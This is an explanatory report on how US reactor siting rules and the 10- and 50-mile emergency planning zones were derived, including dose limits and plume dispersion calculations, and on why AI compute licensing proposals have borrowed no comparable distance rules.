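# Why reactor siting rules and emergency planning zones have no counterpart for AI compute facilities

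## What are reactor siting rules, and why compare an AI data center with a reactor?

In US nuclear law, reactor siting rules govern where a nuclear reactor may be built and how close to it people may live. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses civilian reactors, checks a proposed site against these rules before it lets a company build. Related rules cover emergency planning zones, the areas around a plant for which officials decide in advance how they would protect the public after an accident. Both sets of rules use distance from the reactor as a form of protection.

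People who want governments to license the most powerful AI systems have often modeled their proposals on nuclear regulation. They have borrowed the permit and the duty to prove safety but not, it seems, the rule that a facility must be kept at a distance from where people live. This may be an oversight, or it may be that distance does little to protect people from the dangers of a computing facility. To tell which, we have to start with what the nuclear rules do.

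### The license and the land around a reactor

A reactor license is permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to build or run a particular reactor at a particular place. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes two routes to getting one. On the traditional route, a company needs a construction permit before it builds and an operating license before it starts the plant. A newer route joins the two into one combined license. The article also describes the early site permit, which lets a developer settle most questions about a location before applying to build there. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Emergency Preparedness at Nuclear Power Plants*, the agency can still shut down any licensed reactor that does not give reasonable assurance of protecting public health and safety.

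The Code of Federal Regulations' *Reactor Site Criteria* (2013) lists the reactor's design, construction and operation as the primary factors in public safety. Siting adds another layer of protection. Nuclear engineers call this approach defense in depth, which means using several separate layers so that the failure of one does not by itself expose the public. The siting rules rely on three terms, which the same regulation defines.

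The exclusion area is the land around the reactor where the licensee controls all activity and can remove people and property. Normally nobody may live there. A highway, railroad or waterway may cross it if the licensee has arranged to control traffic in an emergency.

The low-population zone immediately surrounds the exclusion area. People live there, but few enough that the authorities would have a reasonable chance of protecting them in a serious accident. The regulation sets no maximum number of residents, because how many people could be protected depends on local facts such as the number and size of the highways, the extent of advance planning and where in the zone people live.

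The population center distance is the distance from the reactor to the nearest boundary of a densely populated center with more than about 25,000 residents. This boundary is the edge of the actual settlement, regardless of the official city limits.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Non-seismic siting criteria*, in force in July 2026, still use these definitions. Every power reactor site must have an exclusion area and a low-population zone, whose sizes depend on calculated radiation doses, and reactors should be located away from very densely populated centers. Thinly settled land is preferred, but regulators can still approve a site in a moderately populated area outside a big city on safety, environmental or economic grounds.

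Emergency planning zones mark out where officials must have an emergency plan, but do not restrict who may live there. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Emergency Planning Zones* describes two around each plant. The first extends about 10 miles and deals with the plume, the cloud of radioactive material that people might inhale. Plans there cover sheltering, evacuation and, where appropriate, potassium iodide pills, which protect the thyroid gland. The second extends about 50 miles and deals with what people eat and drink, so its plans include bans on contaminated food and water. The size and shape of the zones vary from plant to plant.

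Some of these reactor rules may soon loosen. In July 2026 the NRC proposed to keep its preference for low-density areas but accept a more populated site if an assessment of the risks and benefits to society justified it. The proposal would also let emergency planning zones scale with each reactor's hazard. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, was aiming for commission review of a final rule around the end of 2026 or early in 2027, Power Magazine reported. The proposal was evidently still pending in October, because the agency then finalized a different rule and called it the first major change to its reactor regulations under the executive order behind the reforms, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*.

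### What an AI cluster holds

A data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, full of computers. The ones that matter for AI licensing hold a frontier cluster, a group of AI chips at one site or several linked sites that is large enough to train or run the most capable models. A workload is a computing job on the cluster, such as training a new model or serving a finished one to users. Training produces the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model, even in another country.

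These definitions already make the comparison a little inexact. A reactor's dangerous material is in its core and spent fuel, and it stays on the site in normal operation. A cluster can switch from forecasting the weather to training a frontier model without any change that a neighbor would notice, and its most sensitive data can be copied elsewhere over a network connection.

Companies also build the two kinds of facility in different surroundings. *Nuclear fusion for AI* (2026), a paper about powering data centers with fusion, maps existing and planned data centers in the United States and finds most of them close to major urban areas. The map covers all kinds of data centers, so it provides little evidence about frontier clusters, but it shows that the industry has grown without anything like the reactor rules' preference for sparsely populated land.

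### Why writers on AI reach for nuclear licensing

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, attributes part of the appeal to the "sheer physicality, scarcity and cost" of training frontier models. Belfield projects that the largest training run possible in 2030 would need tens of millions of top-end chips and 5 gigawatts of power, about the demand of a city of a million people. Few companies could pay for such a run, and none could easily hide it. The supply chain is also narrow. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of states that restricts nuclear exports, keeps a control list of goods that each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in making AI chips have between one and three. A government could therefore find the projects that matter and make their supply of chips depend on good behavior. Belfield grants that this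 holds only while better models keep requiring bigger concentrations of hardware. Much more efficient algorithms, or a much better ability to spread one training run over many sites, would weaken the case.

Licensing also means that a regulator decides before the danger arises. In *Certified Safe* (2024), Salvador objects that any firm in the United States could train a model of any size, with any number of computers, at whatever risk it chose to accept. The paper proposes approval regulation, which bars a company from selling a product, and sometimes from developing it, until a regulator has seen evidence of its safety. Fields other than nuclear power also require approval in advance. The paper bases its scheme mainly on aircraft certification, and the approval of new drugs works in a similar way.

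Some writers borrow a more specific idea from reactor regulation, that developers must show their risks fall below a numerical limit. In *Affirmative safety* (2024), Wasil, Clymer and colleagues draw on nuclear safety and other fields to propose that developers present evidence that certain risks stay below thresholds set by a regulator. *Taking control* (2023), an earlier set of policies against extinction risks from AI, would forbid development above a certain amount of computing power without such evidence. It cites as an example an NRC rule that a reactor developer must show a chance of less than 0.1% of raising cancer risks for nearby residents. This slightly misstates the rule. The NRC's 1986 policy goal is that a plant should add no more than 0.1% to the cancer deaths that the nearby population would suffer from all other causes. Under either wording, the threshold concerns the risk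 to people who live near a particular place. The AI proposal also uses a risk threshold, but does not tie it to people living near a site, and developers must meet it if they use more than a set amount of computing power.

The proposal that names the NRC most directly is similar. In *Governing AI R&D*, a study of which AI regulations would survive in US courts, Mark and Scher (2025) offer the NRC as one of three models for an approval system, alongside the agencies for aviation and drugs. They borrow the NRC's requirement for both a construction permit and an operating license, and its rule that a reactor must include features to prevent accidents. They write that the corresponding features in a frontier AI system would be air-gapping, which means keeping the computers off any outside network, and measures against exfiltration, the copying of weights out of the facility. Both control the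 flow of information, so their effectiveness would not depend on where the facility is.

### How the literature sorts its borrowings

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain and sorts them by the problem they address. One group covers the early years of a transformative technology, such as physicists' attempts at secrecy before the atomic bomb. Another covers rivalry and deterrence between states, and a third covers international bodies and treaties, with the International Atomic Energy Agency as the favorite model. Lessons from the NRC belong to the fourth group, on domestic safety regulation, which Hatz describes as relatively new and rather optimistic. Works in this group recommend a single oversight body with a clear mandate, risk thresholds set in advance, a strong safety culture inside companies,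 and incident reporting systems. One of them examines nuclear liability law, which concentrates liability on a plant's operator and often caps it.

None of the borrowings that Hatz describes is a siting or evacuation rule. This evidence is only suggestive, because the nuclear search terms that Hatz gives as examples include "arms control", "IAEA" and "nonproliferation", which would find papers on weapons and treaties more readily than papers on the land around a power plant.

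The analogy as a whole has many critics. Hatz reports that Stewart, writing in 2023, objected among other things that AI is digital and hard to detect. This is compatible with Belfield's argument, which starts from the visibility of the infrastructure, because Stewart means the AI itself, not the buildings that house it. An inspector can find a 5-gigawatt campus, but it is much harder to find out which workload it is running or to find a copy of the weights that has left the building. According to Hatz, Sastry and colleagues, who favor governing AI through its hardware, also acknowledge that releasing trained weights creates a proliferation risk with no direct nuclear parallel.

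Hatz answers the critics that an analogy can be useful even where it fails, because finding out that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI teaches us something. Siting is a good candidate for this kind of comparison, but nobody in the review seems to have made it.

### Has anyone proposed distance rules for compute?

Three general searches on the licensing of compute, covering preprints since 2025, the web and the news, found no bill, law or paper that would set a minimum distance from population or require evacuation planning because of what an AI model might do. None of the searches used distance or evacuation rules as search terms, so they could have missed a proposal published somewhere obscure. One proposal would place large AI data centers away from cities, but to limit casualties if a rival state attacks the buildings.

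The proposed licensing schemes apply to the training and deployment of AI models. ControlAI, a campaign group, proposes that developers need a license to train any model using more than 10^25 operations. The most prominent bill in Congress, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, takes a similar approach. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026. It would pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, and would then require federal approval before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, reports that the pause would also apply above 10^25 operations. Companies would have to give the head of the department complete access to their data centers,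 according to Wilkins (2026) in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* compares the maximum penalty of 20 years in prison to the existing punishment for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. None of the provisions described in these accounts concerns where a data center is located.

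There also appears to be no US federal license to operate a compute facility as of December 2026, though the evidence is indirect. The Senate and House versions of the Sanders–Casar bill were both in committee in November. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that an executive order of June 2026 created only a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release. The law firm King & Spalding says a package of bills from Senator Mark Warner aims to impose mandatory oversight on frontier models and their data centers, while the executive branch now relies on a voluntary framework. If a federal operating license already existed, these proposals would presumably amend it. This inference does not extend to state law.

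Local governments do restrict where data centers go. Landes counts roughly 45 ballot measures on data centers in the November 2026 elections, including about 33 restrictive ones that passed, and names utility bills, noise and strain on infrastructure as the main concerns. These are objections to living near a large industrial facility, and they would apply equally to a data center that didn't run AI.

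A town may keep a data center away from people because of its noise, much as the NRC does with a reactor because of its radiation. Both are local hazards, meaning that the expected harm to a person falls as that person's distance from the facility grows. Do the reactor rules depend on the hazard being local, and are the harms an AI model could cause local too?

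## How does the NRC decide how far a reactor must stand from people?

The reactor rules depend on the hazard being local, since there would be no way to set a boundary if the radiation dose were the same at every distance. A company assumes a serious accident and calculates the dose a person would receive at each distance from the reactor. It then draws the boundary where the dose falls to a limit the NRC has set.

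The NRC states its limits in rem, the US unit of radiation dose (100 rem equal 1 sievert). A new power reactor normally has to meet three criteria:

- A person at any point on the boundary of the exclusion area must not receive more than 25 rem in any two-hour period after the release begins.
- A person at any point on the outer edge of the low-population zone must not receive more than 25 rem during the entire time that the radioactive cloud takes to pass.
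- The nearest population center must be at least one and one-third times as far from the reactor as the outer edge of the low-population zone is.

The two dose limits appear in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *General Site Suitability Criteria for Nuclear Power Stations* (2024), usually called Regulatory Guide 4.7, and the distance rule is in the Code of Federal Regulations. The 25 rem is the total dose from radiation outside the body and from radioactive material the person has breathed in or swallowed.

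The two dose criteria use hypothetical people. A company has to calculate the dose at its exclusion boundary even if the nearest house is 10 miles away, and the calculated dose is the same whether one person or a thousand would be standing there. The population center distance, by contrast, depends on where people actually live.

### Where the numbers came from

The criteria date from the early 1960s, when the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the NRC's predecessor, licensed reactors. In February 1961 the AEC proposed siting guides with a sample calculation in an appendix. Many commenters disliked the appendix because they thought a single example with fixed numbers would make the guides inflexible and put too much weight on isolation, which engineered safeguards might one day replace.

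The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) wanted industry, local officials and the public to know how it judged a site, according to its April 9 press release, *AEC Approves Reactor Site Criteria Guides* (1962). The guides became Part 100 of the federal regulations on energy. The AEC moved the calculation from the appendix to a separate publication, Technical Information Document 14844.

The original 1962 criteria remain in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Determination of exclusion area, low population zone, and population center distance*. At each boundary, they limit the dose to 25 rem to the whole body and 300 rem to the thyroid from radioactive iodine. The thyroid has its own limit because the body concentrates iodine there. At the exclusion boundary, the original criteria count only the two hours right after the release begins. The newer wording, "any 2-hour period", also covers an accident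 in which the worst two hours come later. In July 2026 the original criteria still applied to testing reactors and to power reactors with applications filed before January 10, 1997.

The AEC used 25 rem, along with 300 rem for the thyroid, as a reference value for comparing sites, on the understanding that the accident in question was extremely unlikely. The 25 rem figure matched the dose that radiation workers could receive once in a lifetime, in an accident or emergency, without it counting toward their exposure record. In the statement that introduced Part 100 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the AEC warned against reading 25 rem as a dose that the government considered safe for a member of the public.

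The same statement explains the population center distance, which the AEC added for two reasons. It wanted to keep the combined dose to a large population low and to protect cities from an accident worse than the one in the calculation, since a city might be impossible to evacuate or shelter in time. No single criterion achieved both aims, but the AEC chose a distance rule because it roughly met them at several projects the agency had already evaluated and matched its existing practice. The multiple of one and one-third is therefore a rule of thumb. The AEC also said that a very large city might need a greater distance.

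### From the reactor core to a person downwind

The calculation starts with the source term, which is the amount, type and timing of radioactive material that the company assumes will escape. Document 14844, formally titled *Calculation of Distance Factors for Power and Test Reactor Sites* (DiNunno, Anderson and colleagues, 1962), uses the example of a water-cooled reactor in which a major pipe breaks, the cooling water escapes and the fuel melts. Engineers called this the maximum credible accident, meaning that they considered no more hazardous accident believable.

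A reactor that has run for a long time contains a large stock of fission products, the radioactive atoms left over when uranium splits. DiNunno and colleagues assumed the accident would release all of the noble gases (xenon and krypton), half of the halogens (chiefly iodine) and 1% of the solids into the reactor building. Together these make up about 15% of the fission products' radioactivity. They then assumed that half of the released iodine would stick to surfaces inside the building, leaving a quarter of the core's iodine in the air.

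DiNunno and colleagues then assumed that the containment, the sealed building around the reactor, would leak 0.1% of its contents per day, at a constant rate, until the iodine had decayed to an insignificant amount. Most of the iodine would decay before it could get out. For each megawatt of heat the reactor produces, the core holds about 25,000 curies (a unit of radioactivity) of iodine-131, the isotope that contributes most of the dose. Only about 72 of those curies, or roughly 0.3%, would ever reach the open air, and only about half a curie would do so in the first two hours. This difference is why the low-population zone extends much farther than the exclusion area, even though the dose limits at the two boundaries are the same.

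The weather then determines how much the air dilutes the escaping material. DiNunno and colleagues chose unfavorable conditions, with a wind of 1 meter per second, slower than walking pace, that never changes direction, and stable air that mixes poorly with the air above it. They expected air like this between 15% and 25% of the time in most of the United States.

The last step is to calculate the dose. A person standing in the cloud breathes in iodine at a known rate, and some of it lodges in the thyroid. The person also receives gamma rays directly from the material still inside the reactor building. For the exclusion area, DiNunno and colleagues calculated both doses and used whichever required the greater distance. For the low-population zone, inhaled iodine determined the distance under their assumptions.

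For a reactor producing 1,500 megawatts of heat, the calculated exclusion distance is 0.88 miles, the low-population zone extends to 13.3 miles and the population center distance is 17.7 miles. For a 100-megawatt reactor, the three distances are 0.25, 2.2 and 2.9 miles.

DiNunno and colleagues compared the method's results with 15 reactor projects that companies and agencies had proposed or had permission to build, and found a loose match. The Dresden plant in Illinois had exactly the exclusion distance the method gave, half a mile, but Consolidated Edison's plant in New York had 0.30 miles where the method gave 0.48. Two of the 15 were closer to a population center than the method would have put them. They were content with this because they had set out to produce distances roughly in line with current practice. So the calculation partly described what regulators already considered reasonable,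 as well as giving them a way to judge new sites.

### A worked example

The central piece of the calculation is a formula for how a cloud thins out as it drifts downwind. For a release at ground level, and a person on the ground directly in the path of the cloud, it is:

concentration / release rate = 1 / (π u σy σz)

Here u is the wind speed, and σy and σz measure how far the cloud has spread sideways and vertically. Doubling the wind speed halves the concentration because the same material is stretched over twice the length of air. As the cloud spreads, the material also passes through a larger area, so each breath contains less of it.

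For the stable weather in their example, DiNunno and colleagues calculated the sideways spread as σy = 0.40 × d^0.75 / √2 and the vertical spread as σz = 0.07 × d^0.75 / √2, where d is the distance downwind in meters. At 1 kilometer, these are about 50 meters and 9 meters. With a wind of 1 meter per second, the concentration divided by the release rate is 1 / (3.14 × 1 × 50.3 × 8.8), or about 0.00072 seconds per cubic meter. If the building leaked 1 curie every second, each cubic meter of air at that point would contain about 0.00072 curies.

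The table shows the same calculation at greater distances. The last column gives the thyroid dose from the cloud's entire passage for a 1,500-megawatt reactor, based on Document 14844's figure of nearly 20 rem per megawatt at 1 kilometer.

| Distance | Sideways spread (σy) | Vertical spread (σz) | Concentration / release rate (s/m³) | Compared with 1 km | Thyroid dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 50 m | 9 m | 0.00072 | 1 | about 29,000 rem |
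| 3 km | 115 m | 20 m | 0.00014 | about 1/5 | about 5,600 rem |
| 10 km | 283 m | 49 m | 0.000023 | about 1/32 | about 920 rem |
| 16 km | 402 m | 70 m | 0.000011 | about 1/64 | about 460 rem |

The dose is still above the 300-rem limit at 16 kilometers. It falls to the limit at about 21 kilometers (13.3 miles), where DiNunno and colleagues put the edge of the low-population zone.

Both spreads grow with the distance to the power 0.75, so their product grows with the distance to the power 1.5. Doubling the distance cuts the dose by a factor of about 2.8, and increasing it tenfold cuts the dose by a factor of about 32. Most of the reduction happens close to the plant. Moving a person from 1 kilometer away to 3 cuts the dose by about four-fifths, while moving them from 10 kilometers to 16 cuts the much smaller dose there by about half.

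By the same relationship, a reactor twice as powerful needs a low-population zone that extends about 1.6 times as far. Safety equipment can replace some of that distance. If filters and water sprays removed 90% of the airborne iodine, the edge of the zone for the 1,500-megawatt reactor would move in from 13.3 miles to just under 3. DiNunno and colleagues left such equipment out of their calculation, but estimated that it could reduce the iodine by a factor of 10 to 1,000.

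If the weather at a site would not dilute a release enough to meet the dose limits, Regulatory Guide 4.7 directs the designer to add safety features that compensate. A company with a fixed piece of land can therefore start from the site boundary and work out what kind of plant it needs to build.

### What the formula leaves out

Most of the formula's simplifications exaggerate the dose from a real accident. If the release lasted for days, shifts in the wind could lower the dose at any one spot by a factor of 2 to 50. At most sites, about three-quarters of the time, the weather would disperse the cloud 5 to 1,000 times better than the formula assumes. Some of the material would settle on the ground along the way, and the leak would slow as the steam in the building condensed and the pressure dropped. The formula also gives the concentration at the center of the cloud, so a person off to one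 side would breathe in less.

Other omissions have the opposite effect. Beyond about 7 miles, a newer dispersion method already available in 1962 predicted somewhat higher concentrations, so the 16-kilometer row of the table is probably too low. The air is occasionally even more stable than DiNunno and colleagues assumed. Hills, valleys and shorelines can also trap or steer a cloud, so companies must now study the weather at the site itself.

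The most important assumption is that the containment building stays intact. DiNunno and colleagues wrote that if it failed completely at the start of the accident, the consequences would grow by many orders of magnitude, and radiation from contaminated ground could become important too. The core could also release up to six times as much radioactivity into the building as they had assumed. They believed that their method gave distances that were too large overall, but they were judging accidents in which the building stays intact.

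The population center distance matters because both dose limits apply to an accident in which the containment holds in most of the radioactive material. The additional distance to the nearest city offers some protection if the containment does not.

### How many people may live nearby

None of the three criteria limits the total number of people living around a reactor. A site could satisfy all of them and still be surrounded by towns of 20,000 people, each too small to count as a population center. Regulatory Guide 4.7 addresses this with a population density test.

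Under the guide, a site should preferably have no more than 500 people per square mile, averaged over any distance from the reactor out to 20 miles. To apply the test, a company draws a circle around the reactor, counts everyone inside it and divides by the area, then does the same for circles of other sizes. A 20-mile circle covers about 1,260 square miles, so it could contain up to about 630,000 people, compared with about 39,000 for a 5-mile circle. Since the limit applies to every circle, a site with a city of 100,000 within 5 miles would fail the test even if the land beyond it were empty.

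The count includes people who work or spend their holidays in the area, weighted by the fraction of time they are there. The density should be within the limit when the NRC first approves the site and for about five years afterward. If the population grows later, the NRC expects the operator to update the plant's emergency plan but does not treat the growth as a reason to refuse a license renewal.

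The guide is advice, and a company can depart from it with a good enough justification. If the density is somewhat above 500, the company should look especially hard at less populated alternatives, but the NRC may still accept the site because it has stronger ground, better road access or shorter power lines. Under the guide, companies should avoid sites where the density is well above 500.

The 20-mile distance suits large water-cooled reactors, but makers of smaller designs have little reason to count people that far away. The 2024 revision of the guide gave them an alternative, which the NRC's commissioners had already approved, according to the Federal Register (2024). The company calculates how far from the reactor a person could receive a dose of 1 rem in the 30 days after an accident, and applies the limit of 500 people per square mile out to twice that distance. If the 1-rem distance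 were 1 mile, the company would need to count people only within 2 miles, where the limit allows about 6,300 people.

### Part 53: weighing risks against benefits

In March 2026 the NRC approved Part 53, new licensing rules that a company can choose instead of the older ones. Campbell (2026) notes in *Navigating Nuclear* that these rules rely much more heavily on probabilistic risk assessment, a method that estimates how likely different accidents are and how much damage each would do. DiNunno and colleagues had written that the technology of 1962 could not support such estimates for all the important factors, which is partly why they built their method around one assumed accident.

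Part 53's siting rule, § 53.530 in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Siting Requirements*, keeps both dose limits of 25 rem, one for any two hours at the exclusion boundary and the other for the passage of the cloud at the outer edge of the low-population zone. Under the third criterion, the company can now either keep the nearest population center at least one and one-third times as far away as the edge of the low-population zone, or ask the NRC to accept the site after comparing the risks to society with the benefits. The same comparison can justify a site near a very densely populated center, though areas with few people still have preference under the rule.

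### The 2026 proposal to change Part 100

The proposal of July 2026 would bring the same option into Part 100, for companies that use the older licensing routes. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* gives examples of the risks and benefits a company would compare. The risks include a higher combined dose to the population and greater economic losses after an accident, and the benefits include reusing the infrastructure of a retired fossil-fuel plant. The proposal would allow a reactor inside a densely populated center if the comparison justified it. The NRC has not yet written guidance on how to make the comparison.

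A separate part of the proposal would sort reactors into two tiers. A reactor would belong to Tier 1 if its company could show an unmitigated dose of less than 25 rem at the exclusion boundary. "Unmitigated" means, roughly, that the calculation counts no benefit from the systems meant to limit the accident. The NRC chose this test because a single earthquake or flood could disable all of those systems at once. Every other power reactor would fall into Tier 2, including any whose unmitigated dose nobody had calculated.

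The Tier 1 test determines how thoroughly a company must investigate its site, using the same 25 rem dose as the siting criteria. A Tier 2 company would have to supply detailed data on subjects such as earthquake recurrence, groundwater and the materials under the foundations, while a Tier 1 company could do a smaller study. Passing the test would not by itself allow a company to build a reactor closer to a city, because the comparison of risks and benefits is a separate step, open to both tiers.

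The proposal was apparently still pending in October 2026, when the NRC finished a narrower rule. That rule lets companies reuse test data from government reactor projects, according to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*.

### The dispute over relaxing the rules

The proposal responds to the variety of new reactors. The NRC says its current siting rules set the same requirements for every new power reactor, regardless of its size or the harm an accident could do, because the agency wrote them mainly for large water-cooled plants. Site investigations are slow and expensive, and a company with a very small reactor has to do the same work as one with a full-size plant, even if the small reactor could not give a neighbor a dose of 25 rem with all its safety systems out of action.

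Power Magazine quotes Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, as saying that the proposal would remove "rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism". Nieh also argued that offering companies several routes is better than making them ask for exemptions, which he called inefficient and unpredictable. The NRC estimates that the whole package would save the agency and the industry a net $1.86 billion before discounting, but siting is only one of its 17 measures, so this figure is a poor measure of the value of relaxing the distance rule.

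The most direct argument against relaxing the rule, and the AEC's original reason for it, is that the extra distance to a city protects people when the reactor's design does not perform as planned. A company can meet both dose limits on paper by designing a containment that leaks very little, but if it replaces the distance with a comparison of risks and benefits, it gives up some of that protection.

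The objection is fairly weak for a design that passes the Tier 1 test, because the test already assumes that the safety systems have failed. It is much stronger for a large reactor whose low dose at the boundary depends on its containment. The proposal would let both kinds of reactor use the comparison, so the NRC's best argument, which is about small reactors, supports only part of the proposal.

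A regulator can verify a distance with a map, but checking the comparison would take experienced staff and a good deal of judgment, because it means weighing a small chance of contaminating a city against the value of an existing power line. FedScoop reports that the NRC has been losing people faster than usual, and that the White House's 2027 budget would cut nearly 200 more full-time positions. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency had lost its most senior and experienced people.

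The October rule on test data set off a similar argument. Its supporters, including the Heritage Foundation and the reactor companies Valar Atomics and Deep Fission, called the traditional licensing routes slow and expensive. Skeptics included the Union of Concerned Scientists and the Oregon Department of Energy, and opponents feared weaker independent oversight and lower safety standards. The NRC answered that companies would still have to meet every existing requirement. These groups were commenting on the reuse of data, so their views on siting may differ. The NRC could not give quite the same answer about siting, because that change is meant to let a company replace one of the requirements.

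## How were the 10-mile and 50-mile emergency planning zones set?

The siting calculation assumes that the building around a reactor holds in most of the radioactive material. Emergency planners cannot assume this, and in the mid-1970s they had no official distance to plan for. Federal rules had required companies to prepare emergency plans since 1970, but did not specify what accident to plan for or what area the plans should cover. In 1976 an association of state radiation officials asked the NRC to identify the most severe accident for which state and local governments should prepare.

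The NRC and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) formed a task force to answer the request. *Planning Basis for the Development of State and Local Government Radiological Emergency* (Collins, Grimes and Galpin, 1978), usually called NUREG-0396, set out the task force's conclusions and introduced the 10-mile and 50-mile zones.

### Choosing what to plan for

The task force decided not to base the zones on a single accident, because each one releases different material at a different speed. Collins and colleagues instead looked at the consequences of a wide range of accidents and used probabilities to decide how much weight to give the severe ones. This approach fell between preparing for nothing, because a serious release was unlikely, and preparing for the worst accident physically possible.

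They considered setting a probability below which an accident would not need a plan, but nobody planned for other disasters that way. For example, the government had mapped the land that the worst flood in a century would cover, but did not explicitly require an emergency response plan there. They also considered a cost-benefit test, but without a real accident to learn from, they could not put a dollar value on the injuries a plan would prevent. They concluded that planning for reactor accidents was "a matter of prudence rather than necessity".

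The milder accidents in their range were design basis accidents, which a plant's safety equipment has to be able to handle. The most severe of these was usually a loss of cooling water through a broken pipe, much like the example in the siting calculation. The more severe accidents were core melts. In some of these, the molten fuel melts through the containment and thousands of curies escape. In the worst, the containment bursts and hundreds of millions of curies escape directly into the air.

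The task force used the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 federal assessment, for the likelihood of a core melt. The study put it at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. This estimate was very uncertain because the study had analyzed only two reactors in detail and reviewers disputed parts of it. Collins and colleagues said that the results confirmed their judgment about planning distances, so the 10-mile distance was not based on the probabilities alone.

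### The doses that trigger action

A protective action guide is the projected dose at which federal guidance advises officials to shelter or evacuate people. The projected dose is what a person would receive if nobody took protective action. In 1978, the guides for a passing radioactive cloud were 1 to 5 rem to the whole body and 5 to 25 rem to the thyroid. According to *Emergency Planning Considerations for Advanced Nuclear Power Reactors* (Farnum, Jones and colleagues, 2020), the EPA's 2017 manual still has a range of 1 to 5 rem, now counted over four days, and advises that evacuation normally start at 1 rem.

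These doses are far below the 25 rem in the siting rules. The government would accept a site where a person at the boundary could receive 25 rem, yet tell officials to evacuate people at 1 rem. Collins and colleagues explained that the two numbers have separate uses. Regulators use the siting dose to test a plant and its site under pessimistic assumptions before construction. Officials use the guide to decide what to do in a real accident, when it makes sense to avoid even a modest dose if they can do so safely. Neither number is meant as an acceptable dose, and some people could receive more than the guide dose even if officials followed a good plan.

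With the guides in hand, the task force could ask how far from a reactor the projected dose might exceed them.

### Why 10 miles

Collins and colleagues began with a plant that only just met the siting limits, where a person at the exclusion boundary would receive 25 rem to the whole body and 300 rem to the thyroid in two hours. They calculated doses farther out using the rule from the siting calculation, that dose is inversely proportional to distance to the power 1.5. The table shows their results for a plant whose exclusion boundary is half a mile from the reactor, about the median distance at the time.

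| Distance from reactor | Whole-body dose in 2 hours | Thyroid dose in 2 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 miles | 25 rem | 300 rem |
| 1 mile | 8.8 rem | 105 rem |
| 1.5 miles | 4.8 rem | 57 rem |
| 2.5 miles | 2.2 rem | 27 rem |
| 5 miles | 0.8 rem | 9.6 rem |
| 10 miles | 0.28 rem | 3.3 rem |

The whole-body dose drops to the lower guide of 1 rem at about 4 miles, and the thyroid dose drops to its lower guide of 5 rem at about 7.5 miles. If the exclusion boundary were a mile out, both distances would double, to about 15 miles for the thyroid dose. The calculation again assumes a constant wind, which exaggerates the dose, but it counts only two hours of exposure, and the dose over the whole accident could be several times larger.

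The task force collected the doses that companies had calculated for 129 reactors, assuming unfavorable weather. These doses were usually below the siting limits. At 10 miles, the typical two-hour dose was about 4 rem to the thyroid and 0.1 rem to the whole body. About 30% of the reactors exceeded the lower thyroid guide at that distance, but none exceeded the upper guides beyond 10 miles.

Setting a zone boundary was harder for core melts. If a core melted, the chance that a person would receive more than the guide dose was about 70% at 2 miles, 40% at 5 miles and 30% at 10 miles. Multiplying the 10-mile figure by the chance of a core melt gives about 1.5 in 100,000 per reactor per year. Collins and colleagues estimated that severe reactor accidents were at least 100 times less likely than the hurricanes and tornadoes for which states already had to mount an emergency response.

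Even so, a 30% chance at the edge of the zone is substantial, and the danger clearly extends beyond 10 miles. The better argument for stopping there is that a plan can prevent more early injuries and deaths within that distance than beyond it. Significant early injuries begin at a dose of about 200 rem, and the chance of such a dose drops sharply at about 10 miles. The task force also looked at simulations of a burst containment with 100 people per square mile, in which most of the early deaths were within 10 miles.

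The simulations also compared ways of protecting people. Within 5 miles, evacuation prevented more deaths and injuries than sheltering, as long as nearly everyone left quickly. If people began to leave within an hour, early deaths and injuries fell to roughly zero. Between 5 and 10 miles, sheltering in a basement and moving away soon afterward might work about as well as evacuation. Beyond 10 miles, the choice of action and the speed of carrying it out made little difference to early deaths and injuries. Advance planning therefore did the most good within about 10 miles, and officials could decide what to do farther out once they knew how the accident was developing.

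Officials would usually have some time to act. A release might begin from half an hour to a day after the first sign of trouble, and the cloud would take one to four hours to travel 10 miles. The slow, stable winds that produce the highest doses also give people the longest warning. In a wind of 2 miles per hour, the cloud would take nearly an hour to reach a person 2 miles away. That person could walk out of its path in about six minutes if told which way to go.

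The task force recommended the same distance for every large water-cooled plant. It had considered basing the distance on each plant's low-population zone, but that zone can be small if the plant has good filters and sprays, which a severe accident might disable. Local planners could still adjust the boundary to follow roads, hills or county lines. In an accident, officials would probably act in only part of the planning zone, mainly downwind.

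### Why 50 miles

The 50-mile zone is mainly meant to protect people from contaminated milk. Radioactive iodine settles on grass, cows eat the grass, and the iodine passes into milk that infants drink. For the same amount of iodine-131 in the air, the thyroid dose from milk is about 300 times the dose from breathing. A cloud too thin to justify an evacuation could therefore make milk unsafe tens of miles away.

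The size of this zone depended heavily on which guide the task force used. The existing guidance called for action when the average infant in an area would receive 10 rem to the thyroid. After a core melt, the chance of exceeding that dose was nearly 100% at 1 mile, 80% at 10 miles and 40% at 25 miles. Under that guidance, Collins and colleagues would have recommended a zone of about 25 miles. But they expected new federal advice to put cows on stored feed at as little as 1.5 rem, so they doubled the distance to 50 miles.

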